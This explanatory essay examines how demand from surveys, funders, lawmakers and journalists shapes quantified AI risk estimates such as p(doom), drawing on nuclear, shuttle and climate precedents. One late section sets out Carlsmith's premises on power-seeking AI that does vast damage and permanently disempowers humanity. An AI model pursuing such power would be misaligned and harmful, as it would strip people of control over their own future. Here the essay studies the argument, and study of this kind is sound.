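# How demand for quantified AI risk estimates shapes the estimates themselves

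## What numbers about AI risk are in circulation, and who asks for them?

People often use numbers when they argue in public about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers give the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, forecasters name a year by which machines will match human ability, and laws set an amount of computing above which a model's developer takes on extra duties. An insurer can work out the odds of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Most of the figures are therefore judgments, usually given because a survey team, legislator, grant-maker or interviewer asked for them, and being asked may affect the answers people give.

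Some of the most carefully defined recent probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and forecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. If AI remains only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* treats the gap between the two scenarios as a partial measure of the extra danger from rapid progress, which is relevant to deciding how much to give up to slow the technology or prepare for it.

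A compute threshold determines which companies a law covers. Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. These thresholds are not probabilities, but they are attractive because a developer can estimate before training begins whether a model will exceed them.

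Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and they help people decide how soon to act. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave a loose example on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026. He had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten years or less. According to the Chinese technology desk 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *“AI教父”辛顿*, Hinton also called for stronger global regulation and wondered whether governments would act in time. His forecast is for a danger rather than a level of ability, so it also depends on a view of what very able machines would do.

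### What p(doom) leaves open

The probability of catastrophe also circulates in a much looser form called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The speaker decides what counts as comparable. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The broader meanings are close to what philosophers call existential catastrophe, which is extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The campaign group PauseAI warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that definitions differ and that speakers often give no time horizon.

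Three well-known figures show the problem. Harford (2026) quotes the first in *The problem with P(doom)*, Scribner reports the second, and PauseAI lists the third.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | none given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | none given | none given |
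| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 50% | "cumulative risks" | none given | AI has reached human level |

The percentages don't show that Christiano is the most worried of the three or Hubinger the least, because they are estimates of different things. Extinction is only one kind of catastrophe, and the next decade is only part of the future, so anyone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% must also put the chance of some catastrophe at some time above 10%, and possibly much higher. Hubinger might say 15% or 60% if asked Amodei's question.

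Christiano's figure can't be compared with either until someone supplies another number. By the ordinary rule for combining probabilities,

P(doom) = P(doom | human-level AI) × P(human-level AI) + P(doom | no human-level AI) × P(no human-level AI),

where the vertical bar means "given". Take two people who both accept 50% for the first term. One thinks human-level AI has a 40% chance of ever arriving, the other is certain that it will arrive, and both ignore disasters that could happen without it. Their overall figures are 20% and 50%, although they agree completely about how dangerous the machines would be.

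Estimates can vary greatly with the deadline and the condition attached to them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the same panel using the same definition of catastrophe gave medians between 0.08% and 10%, a 125-fold range, depending only on the date and the pace of progress. The choice of outcome matters at least as much. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Another expert survey, which Scribner charts, put the chance of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%, and from false information at 12.8%. Those respondents presumably had something much smaller in mind than the death of a tenth of humanity, but they were also different people, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

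Estimates of different events can sometimes be ranked, when one event contains the other. Human extinction within a decade would count as a catastrophe by 2050 under the institute's definition. The institute's median expert gives that broader and later event only a 5% chance, even if progress is rapid. So Hubinger seems more worried than the typical expert on that panel.

Comparing one speaker's estimates from different years is not much easier. In 2025 TechSpot reported Hinton's 10 to 20% as the chance that AI would eventually take control away from humans, with no deadline. That July, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) gave his estimate as 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years. By October 2026, Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) gave the 10 to 20% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. PauseAI also changed its note beside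 Hinton's name. In a 2024 copy of its list, the note referred to extinction in the next 30 years "if unregulated"; in a 2025 copy, PauseAI had shortened the period to 20 years and dropped the condition. Hinton's views may have changed, or reporters may have paraphrased him loosely. The percentages hardly changed, so we can't tell which from them alone.

Hinton has disclaimed any precision in his 10 to 20% estimate. He told CNN in August 2026, in remarks that Scribner quotes, that people who estimate such probabilities are "just making a wild guess". When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the estimate was "not grounded on science", Hinton replied, in Constantin's account, that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. If the number is meant only to convey that the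 risk is serious, 10% and 20% serve equally well.

### The forecaster's vocabulary

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, meaning it expresses how strongly a person expects something and isn't based on a frequency or a tested model. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses a six-sided die to show what such a number can conceal. If you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, you might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But any of the three unseen faces could also have a star, so the actual chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6.

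Lohn therefore splits a judgment into certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to one. The probability is then C/(C + N), which for the die is (1/6)/(1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3. Because the formula leaves out I, two experts can both give 25% when one thinks the odds are known (C = 0.25, N = 0.75, I = 0) and the other has almost no evidence either way (C = 0.001, N = 0.003, I = 0.996). Lohn suspects that some of the disagreement over AI risk comes from this sort of imprecise wording rather than from different views of the danger.

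Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that when a superforecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the figure is informative because about 17% of the many other events they gave that chance did happen. The essay objects that p(doom) has no comparable set of predictions to check against. It also lacks a good reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster estimates a new one.

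Expert elicitation is a way to get numerical judgments from experts and combine them. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes one example, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists and superforecasters together to estimate threats to humanity's future.

A procedure like this needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. In its 2026 survey, the institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension looked like a restriction but did not count under the rules, because the models had already been released.

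A conditional forecast is the probability of an event, assuming that something else happens first. The panel's 1% estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 is conditional because it assumes rapid progress.

A scoring rule measures a forecast's accuracy once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A 17% forecast of a ceasefire scores about 0.03 if there is no ceasefire and 0.69 if there is one. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster who cares about the score does best by announcing the probability they believe.

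Forecasts of human extinction lack this incentive. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for research on forecasting, has long insisted that forecasts have a measurable outcome and a deadline, but Harford observes that waiting for the deadline is not wholly satisfactory when the prediction is that everyone will die. In a newer project involving Tetlock, AI forecasters also estimate smaller losses, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives, because people will be alive to observe those. Someone who gives a p(doom) in an interview is not scored, and may care more about the listener's reaction than about accuracy.

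### Who asks, and for what

Funders want estimates of AI risk to help them choose between causes. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety. He calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. A grant-maker could do a similar calculation with dollars to compare AI safety with malaria. But this calculation requires an estimate of how much the work would change the probability, and p(doom) is only an estimate of the probability itself. Two funders who both put p(doom) at 10% can disagree entirely about whether a grant would help.

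Legislators need a legal trigger, a quantity from which a company can tell in advance whether a duty applies. "More than a 1% chance of catastrophe" would make a poor trigger because the company and the regulator would each have their own estimate. Avoiding that problem is much of the appeal of using an amount of computation instead. Lawmakers do listen to people who quote probabilities. A photograph in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, shows Hinton after he addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026, though this is weak evidence that the senators wanted a percentage. Lohn thinks that policymakers, like analysts and the public, want to know how worried to be but often ask how likely a catastrophe is instead.

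Regulators and companies that set risk limits need a narrower estimate, the chance that a particular system with its safeguards in place leads to a particular harm. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute described work closer to this kind of estimate in an online exchange, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*. The institute helps outside institutions improve their decisions, and its work in this area has mostly assessed risks and safeguards related to the use of AI in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

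Economists want probability estimates for cost-benefit analysis. In the simplest version, a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the potential loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability. The amount worth spending is therefore proportional to that reduction, which nobody has measured. If the loss is $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of world output, a precaution that lowers the risk by one percentage point is worth up to $1 trillion, and one that lowers it by a hundredth of a point is worth up to $10 billion.

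Journalists need a headline, and a percentage makes a good one, as in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Speakers have their own purposes too, and Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation among the uses of forecasts, as well as better decisions.

### Three claims about demand

All this demand for numbers probably has some effect on them. But "demand shapes the estimates" could mean three different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

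Demand may change which estimates people make. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about strategists at a large maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Their forecast may have been right, but they made none for the more useful question. To find this effect in AI risk, a researcher would look for important questions that have no estimates because no one with money or authority asked for any.

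Another claim is that demand changes the estimates themselves, so that the same person gives a higher or lower number depending on who is asking, what they are paying for or how they phrase the question. This is the most serious claim and the hardest to prove. A fair test would change only the request and keep the event, deadline and condition the same. Hinton's shifting statements don't provide such a test, because the outcome and deadline changed along with the interviewer.

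Demand may instead change only which estimates other people repeat. Imagine that ninety experts say 2% and ten say 20%, and that reporters quote only the ten. Readers will take 20% to be the expert view, although no expert has changed an answer. Checking for this requires comparing the quoted estimates with the full set they came from. Repetition can also change the time frame or the person attached to a number without changing the number itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, correctly quotes Hubinger's 10% estimate as "within the next decade" but a few lines later gives the time frame as "by 2030". 凤凰网科技 credits the same 10% to Jacob Coxon, a colleague of Hubinger's who had just resigned.

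## By what routes can demand for a number change the number?

A request for an estimate can affect the result at several stages. Whoever asks chooses the question, the respondents and the form of the answer. Respondents may rely on figures they have already seen, or choose a figure for the effect they hope it will have. Afterwards, editors and officials decide which figures to repeat. Nuclear engineers, rocket engineers and climate scientists met most of these problems long before anyone asked for a p(doom), and their cases are better documented.

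### Choosing the question

Researchers tend to write questions that they know how to grade and that a client will pay for. The client wants an answer that is useful and comes soon, but few questions about AI catastrophe have one.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe part of this difficulty as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A question is rigorous if someone can check the answers against the outcome, and relevant if the answer would change what a policymaker does. It is easy to check whether an AI system has passed a particular programming test by next year, but hardly any policy depends on it. Whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 is relevant, but nobody can score the forecasts for decades, and by then it may be too late to act on them. Policymakers most need to know how much a policy would reduce the probability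 of a disaster, but no outcome can settle that forecast, because the policy will either be adopted or not and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

A funder who insists on scored accuracy will therefore tend to get forecasts of minor events. Karger and colleagues want to tie such short-run questions to the long-run one. Forecasters build a conditional tree, in which each early event splits the later ones into branches, and a panel estimates the probabilities on every branch. An early event is worth asking about if it changes the later estimate a lot and if the panel agrees within each branch. The measure is an evidence ratio,

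evidence ratio = |mean P(X | A) − mean P(X | not A)| / (ε + average spread within the branches),

where A is the early event, X is the later one, the spread is the standard deviation of the panel's estimates, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the authors' illustration, A is an AI system scoring over 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and X is annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045. The estimate for X is 45% if A happens and 10% if it doesn't. With standard deviations of, say, 10 and 5 percentage points, the ratio would be about 35/7.5, or 4.7. If A is instead the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, both branches get 15% and the ratio is zero. A high ratio only shows that forecasters think the early event matters, and they could be wrong about that.

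Their other proposal, reciprocal scoring, grades each team of forecasters on how well it predicts the median answer of another team. This method produces scores within days, even for questions about 2070. But the forecasters are then predicting one another's opinions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. Some forecasting studies gain rigor more crudely, by narrowing "existential catastrophe" to a countable number of deaths.

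The best evidence that demand determined which questions researchers studied would be a record of the questions they proposed and dropped, with their reasons. Without such a record, evidence could come from a topic that goes from no estimates to dozens when a funder arrives, even though the science has not changed. A lack of estimates proves little by itself, because researchers may simply not have known how to word the question.

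### Choosing who answers

The people easiest to recruit for a survey on AI catastrophe are those who already think about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the median answer for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a very similar question in 2023, their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

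People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. But the Harvard survey also added a remark about "unimpeded" progress to the question, offered bands instead of a blank space, and took place more than two years later, after AI had become much more capable. Any of these could explain part of the gap.

Asking specialists instead of volunteers creates a different problem. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out that specialists have a career incentive to exaggerate the importance of their subject. Scholars of nuclear proliferation, for example, might overestimate how much of it will occur. When the team scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 against what had happened by 2022, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not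 which borders would move. High numbers from a panel of specialists may therefore reflect professional bias or knowledge of the subject.

A survey team can check for a skewed sample by drawing names at random from a full list of researchers and following up with those who don't reply. If the late responders give much lower numbers, the people who replied readily were unusually worried. If the numbers are about the same, the high estimates probably reflect the opinion of the whole profession, which may have its own biases.

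### Fixing the form of the answer

Many people who worry about AI have never put a percentage on the risk. When a survey requires one, they must convert a vague expectation into a figure, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom).

The unit of time alone can make a large difference to an estimate. Suppose someone believes that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years. Over a century the chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues use this example to show that people can mistakenly add up the years and get 100%, or average them and get 1%. Someone who averages would greatly understate the risk in a survey about the century, but not in one about the coming year.

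Sometimes officials need a kind of number that doesn't exist yet, and scientists create it for them. In the late 1980s the United States and some other countries wanted a climate agreement to cover several greenhouse gases, which required a rate of exchange between them. Scientists supplied the global warming potential, which converts each gas into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The gases stay in the atmosphere for different lengths of time, so the rate depends heavily on the number of years chosen. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* recounts that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) offered three time horizons "as candidates for discussion", but that policymakers soon treated the measure as an unambiguous fact about the climate.

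Clients also tend to want a single number from a group. Suppose ten experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 0.4, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 25 and 50%. A newspaper could truthfully report the median, 4%, or the mean, about 11%.

| Summary | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4% | "Typical expert sees a 4% chance of AI catastrophe" |
| Mean | 11.15% | "Experts put AI catastrophe risk at 11% on average" |
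| Geometric mean | about 3.4% | "Experts' combined estimate of AI catastrophe risk is 3.4%" |
| Share answering at least 10% | 40% | "Four in ten experts see at least a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" |

The median is 4%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 3% and 5%. The mean is the total, 111.5, divided by ten, or 11.15%, and one expert's answer of 50% makes up almost half of that total. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten answers multiplied together, so a change from 0.1% to 1% affects it as much as a change from 5% to 50%. The 40% in the last headline is the largest number in any of the headlines, and a careless reader may mistake it for the risk itself.

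The right way to summarize experts' estimates depends on the summary's purpose. The median describes what a typical expert thinks. The mean suits someone who considers each expert equally likely to have the right probability, while the geometric mean suits someone who thinks experts tend to be wrong by some factor. A funder who used the mean would value halving the risk more than three times as highly as one who used the geometric mean.

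The form's answer format can also change the combined estimate. If the form accepts only whole percentages, the first two experts must write 0 or 1. If both write 1, the geometric mean rises to 4.7%, but if either writes 0, it falls to zero. The median stays at 4% in either case.

Researchers can test whether a form affects the answers by randomly splitting a sample in half and giving each half a different form. A clear difference between the halves would have to come from the forms, although respondents might have read them as two different questions. Knowing whether the researchers chose the summary statistic before they saw the answers helps in judging whether demand influenced that choice. They may also have had an honest statistical reason for it, such as preventing one extreme answer from dominating.

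### Anchoring on published figures

After a figure is published, later respondents may start from it and adjust too little. Their answers can then look like independent support for the original figure.

Language models asked for a risk estimate may also draw on earlier ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a survey question about existential risk. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while human researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 100%. More reasoning barely changed the models' estimates. According to the paper, the estimates probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts, and choices that developers made in aligning the models. A reporter who asks a chatbot about the risk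 may therefore get a version of an old survey result, although the models weren't simply reciting the answer to this question, since the human median was 5%.

The best-known figure to have stayed the same is climate science's range of 1.5–4.5°C for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The climate researcher Pier Siebesma traces the range to a 1979 report by a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney. Lahn explains that modellers had used climate sensitivity to compare their models, but in reports for governments it became shorthand for how much warming to expect. In 1995 Bert Bolin, then the IPCC's chair, made the range one of his key messages to the first conference of countries in the UN climate convention.

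In their 1998 study *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy*, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues asked why the estimated range for climate sensitivity had not moved in two decades, although knowledge of the climate had changed dramatically. They concluded that scientists had kept the numbers but let their meaning shift, so that modellers and officials could keep using the same range for different purposes. Official use also created new demand for estimates of climate sensitivity, which researchers by then treated as a real property of the climate as well as a way to compare models.

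Another explanation is that the evidence didn't yet justify a narrower range. Later revisions give this some support. *Landmark paper on climate sensitivity*, from the Dutch research centre NESSC, describes an international assessment that arrived at 2.6–4.1°C. The IPCC's sixth assessment, according to Skeptical Science, gives a "very likely" range of 2–5°C, which is as wide as the 1979 range. Demand clearly changed how people used the old range and may have helped keep the stated uncertainty from changing, but there is no sign that it determined the original values of 1.5 and 4.5°C.

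Anchoring can affect the people who read estimates as well as those who make them. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) warned that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had fixed the expected outcomes in policymakers' minds, and that policymakers also needed to understand the more extreme possibilities.

An experimenter could test for anchoring by showing a published figure to a random half of the respondents before asking everyone for an estimate. Agreement between old and new estimates isn't enough to show anchoring, since people who have read the same evidence should agree to some extent anyway.

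### Stating a figure for its effect

Someone who knows what an estimate will be used for may choose a number to suit that purpose. Karger and colleagues imagine forecasters who exaggerate how fast extreme weather is worsening because they want a carbon tax. People who consider AI forecasts inflated sometimes suspect a similar motive, but such motives can also lead forecasters to give lower numbers.

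In 1969 a consultant warned American nuclear regulators that a reactor might fail to shut down after a routine fault. General Electric, which sold reactors, put the odds of this at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated the odds at between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, accused the company of using "fake probabilities".

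The physicist Richard Feynman found a similar gap while serving on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Estimates for the main engines varied just as much. NASA's management gave 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000 and NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre 1 in 300, while an independent consultant thought one or two in 100 was reasonable.

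The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew. Because the shuttle did, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

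*Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If the flights were independent, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was about 22% at the engineers' rate and 0.025% at the managers'. A later NASA analysis, reported by collectSPACE, put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. By that estimate, even the engineers were far too optimistic, so the managers' motives can't explain all of the error.

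Feynman gave two possible reasons for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success and secure continued funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Demand changed the figure only if the first reason is right, and Feynman did not decide between them. He was surer that the figure encouraged ordinary citizens to fly on the shuttle as if it were as safe as an airliner.

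If a person gives one number in public and another in private, or changes their number when money depends on being right, that would be better evidence than a difference between two groups. Managers and engineers could give different numbers because they know different things, or because optimists may be more likely to become managers.

### Repeating some figures and not others

If reporters quote only the high estimates or only the low ones, comparing those quotes with the full set of estimates will show the selection but not the reason for it. Reporters may prefer certain experts because those experts know more or because they are easier to reach.

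The history of WASH-1400, the US government's Reactor Safety Study, shows how much can happen to a risk estimate between its calculation and its publication. In 1957 an earlier study for the Atomic Energy Commission had estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The commission maintained that the probability was "exceedingly low", in the range of one in a million a year for each reactor, but admitted that nobody knew exactly how low. An update in the mid-1960s found even worse consequences. One attempt to estimate the probability put it as high as one major accident in 500 years of operation, and another produced figures as low as one in 10^16. The commission did not publish the update.

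By the early 1970s a senator, a federal court and the new Environmental Protection Agency were pressing the commission to justify its confidence. It hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team calculated the probability of an accident from the failure rates of parts such as pumps, valves and power supplies, using diagrams called fault trees that show how those failures could combine.

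Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, uses a staff member's notebook to show what the leadership wanted. The general manager hoped the new study would "bury" the 1957 study. James Ramey, an influential commissioner, opposed any estimate of deaths until Rasmussen had convincing probabilities, and for a time the commission restricted the study accordingly. Ramey agreed to the full study in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the probability of a meltdown with serious health effects at one in a million.

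The detailed calculation in the 1974 draft put the overall probability of an accident at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times the rough figure, although the two did not cover exactly the same event. Much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and faults that disabled several safety systems at once. The value would have been much lower if the commission's hopes had determined it.

Those hopes had more effect on the presentation. Ramey had added a section comparing nuclear power with everyday risks such as cars and aeroplanes, and it became the executive summary. A press release issued with the final report in 1975 said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

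Congressional doubts then led to a review under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. Lewis said in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed. The group praised the fault-tree method but said that the study's executive summary, by far the most widely read part, described the report poorly. They also noticed that the calculations followed regulators' habit of making cautious assumptions, which would have raised some probabilities. They advised analysts who lacked data to state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify".

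The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable, but supported wider use of the method. The demand for reassurance had shaped how officials used the results and how little doubt the summary conveyed. It probably had less effect on the calculated margins of error, which Lewis and colleagues said were too narrow because of poor data and faulty statistics. That demand did not produce the main estimate that the old commission had wanted.

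### Why officials under pressure turn to numbers

This history fits the historian Theodore Porter's argument in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that unelected officials whom outsiders suspect of bias turn to explicit calculation because a decision by the numbers at least looks fair and impersonal. Surfing Complexity's *book review trust in numbers* (2024) summarises Porter as claiming that heavy reliance on quantitative rules is a sign of a field's political weakness, not of its maturity. Trusted professionals also look at the numbers, but they decide by judgment.

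Jerome Ravetz's *In Numbers We Trust*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts some of Porter's examples. In the nineteenth century, British accountants and actuaries fended off standard accounting rules for insurers by insisting on their own skill and discretion. In the United States, the Army Corps of Engineers used cost-benefit analysis to assess water projects while protecting its reputation for impartiality. During the New Deal, its analyses clashed with those of the Bureau of Reclamation. The Corps used a method that suited flood control, while the Bureau's suited irrigation. Their embarrassing quarrel encouraged the refinement and standardisation of such methods.

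The Atomic Energy Commission followed a similar course. In the 1960s, when it couldn't quantify the risk, it defended its reliance on engineering judgment as a virtue. It originally planned a modest new study with a few staff and a budget of about $200,000. After the attacks on the commission's credibility, the study became WASH-1400, which cost several million dollars and employed nearly 60 experts. Political weakness only partly explains the change, because fault trees, computers and data on working reactors had also improved by then.

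The reply to Porter is that numbers also make vague reasoning easier to challenge. Boden and Piattoeva (2020), in *Escaping (from) numbers in education?*, argue that governing by numbers requires a public that accepts their authority, but a highly numerate public can question the numbers and undermine that authority. Ravetz similarly says that open debate has strengthened environmental risk assessment, where everyone knows that values and assumptions affect the results. The commission's phrase "exceedingly low" was almost impossible to refute, but "one in a million" was specific enough to be wrong, and Rasmussen's own team found much likelier routes to an accident. Feynman needed only a line of arithmetic to show what the shuttle managers' figure implied.

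Critics need to see how someone arrived at a number. Lewis and colleagues found WASH-1400 so hard to follow that proper peer review was very difficult, even though it contained calculations. A p(doom) given in an interview usually comes with none, so a critic can ask the speaker for reasons but has nothing to recalculate.

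## What have funders asked for, and what did they get?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an estimate that critics can recalculate. Joe Carlsmith was then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science or military strategy. He split the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

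| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
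| They permanently disempower roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because the figures are multiplied together, small changes to each have a large combined effect. Raising every premise by ten percentage points (and the last one to 100%) would give 12.7%, while lowering every premise by ten would give 1.6%. Carlsmith called his 5% "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. His note announcing the change gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had come to think more likely.

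Critics of this method warn of a "multiple stage fallacy". People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. For someone who never goes above 90%, six premises give at most 53% and ten give at most 35%, so the total can fall just because the author has divided the argument more finely. People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat connected events as more independent than they are. Carlsmith discusses both problems. He adds that his total is a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. As a partial check, he restated the argument with fewer premises and with hopeful instead of gloomy wording. He also points out that a direct forecast can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

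Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, suspects that the report's framing lowers everyone's risk estimates. He would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In a made-up example where lasting safety requires three achievements and someone gives each an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 51% and the risk is 49%. With the question framed this way, reluctance to give high probabilities makes the risk look larger.

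Nothing in the report suggests that Open Philanthropy wanted a particular figure. Carlsmith did warn that the people he most often discussed AI risk with were disproportionately worried about it, and that he was too, since he had chosen to work on the subject at the foundation. A funder that hires people who are worried about AI risk will tend to get higher risk estimates without asking for them.

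### A prize for changing the funder's mind

On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own probabilities on questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change them enough. Its benchmark for AGI was AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that would transform the world just as profoundly.

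| Proposition | Fund's position | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe through loss of control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

The numbers were Nick Beckstead's. He worked at the fund, and his colleagues did not necessarily share his estimates. He described them as fair betting odds and did not claim that they came from a well-tested model. He found Carlsmith's estimates reasonable, though he thought the total was "perhaps somewhat low". The two men's totals are closer than they look, because the fund's 15% is conditional on AGI arriving and has no deadline for the catastrophe. Removing Carlsmith's first premise, which roughly adjusts for the condition that AGI arrives,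 raises his 5% to about 8%.

To win a large prize, an entrant had to change the fund's beliefs by a large amount. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Raising a probability from 15% to 75% means moving the odds from 15:85 to 3:1, a factor of 17. Lowering it from 15% to 3% takes a factor of less than six in the other direction. So a judge who followed the rule would have required much weaker evidence to award the $1.5 million prize for lowering the estimate than the one for raising it. Writers who shared the fund's view could win $200,000 for a new standard account of it, less than a seventh of the top prize for disagreeing.

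One reader pointed out that under this scheme, a writer with evidence on both sides would do best to submit only the evidence for one side, and suggested paying for every shift in proportion to its size. Another replied that small shifts are worth much less than their size suggests, because an update a tenth of the way to a threshold changes few decisions and improves them only a little.

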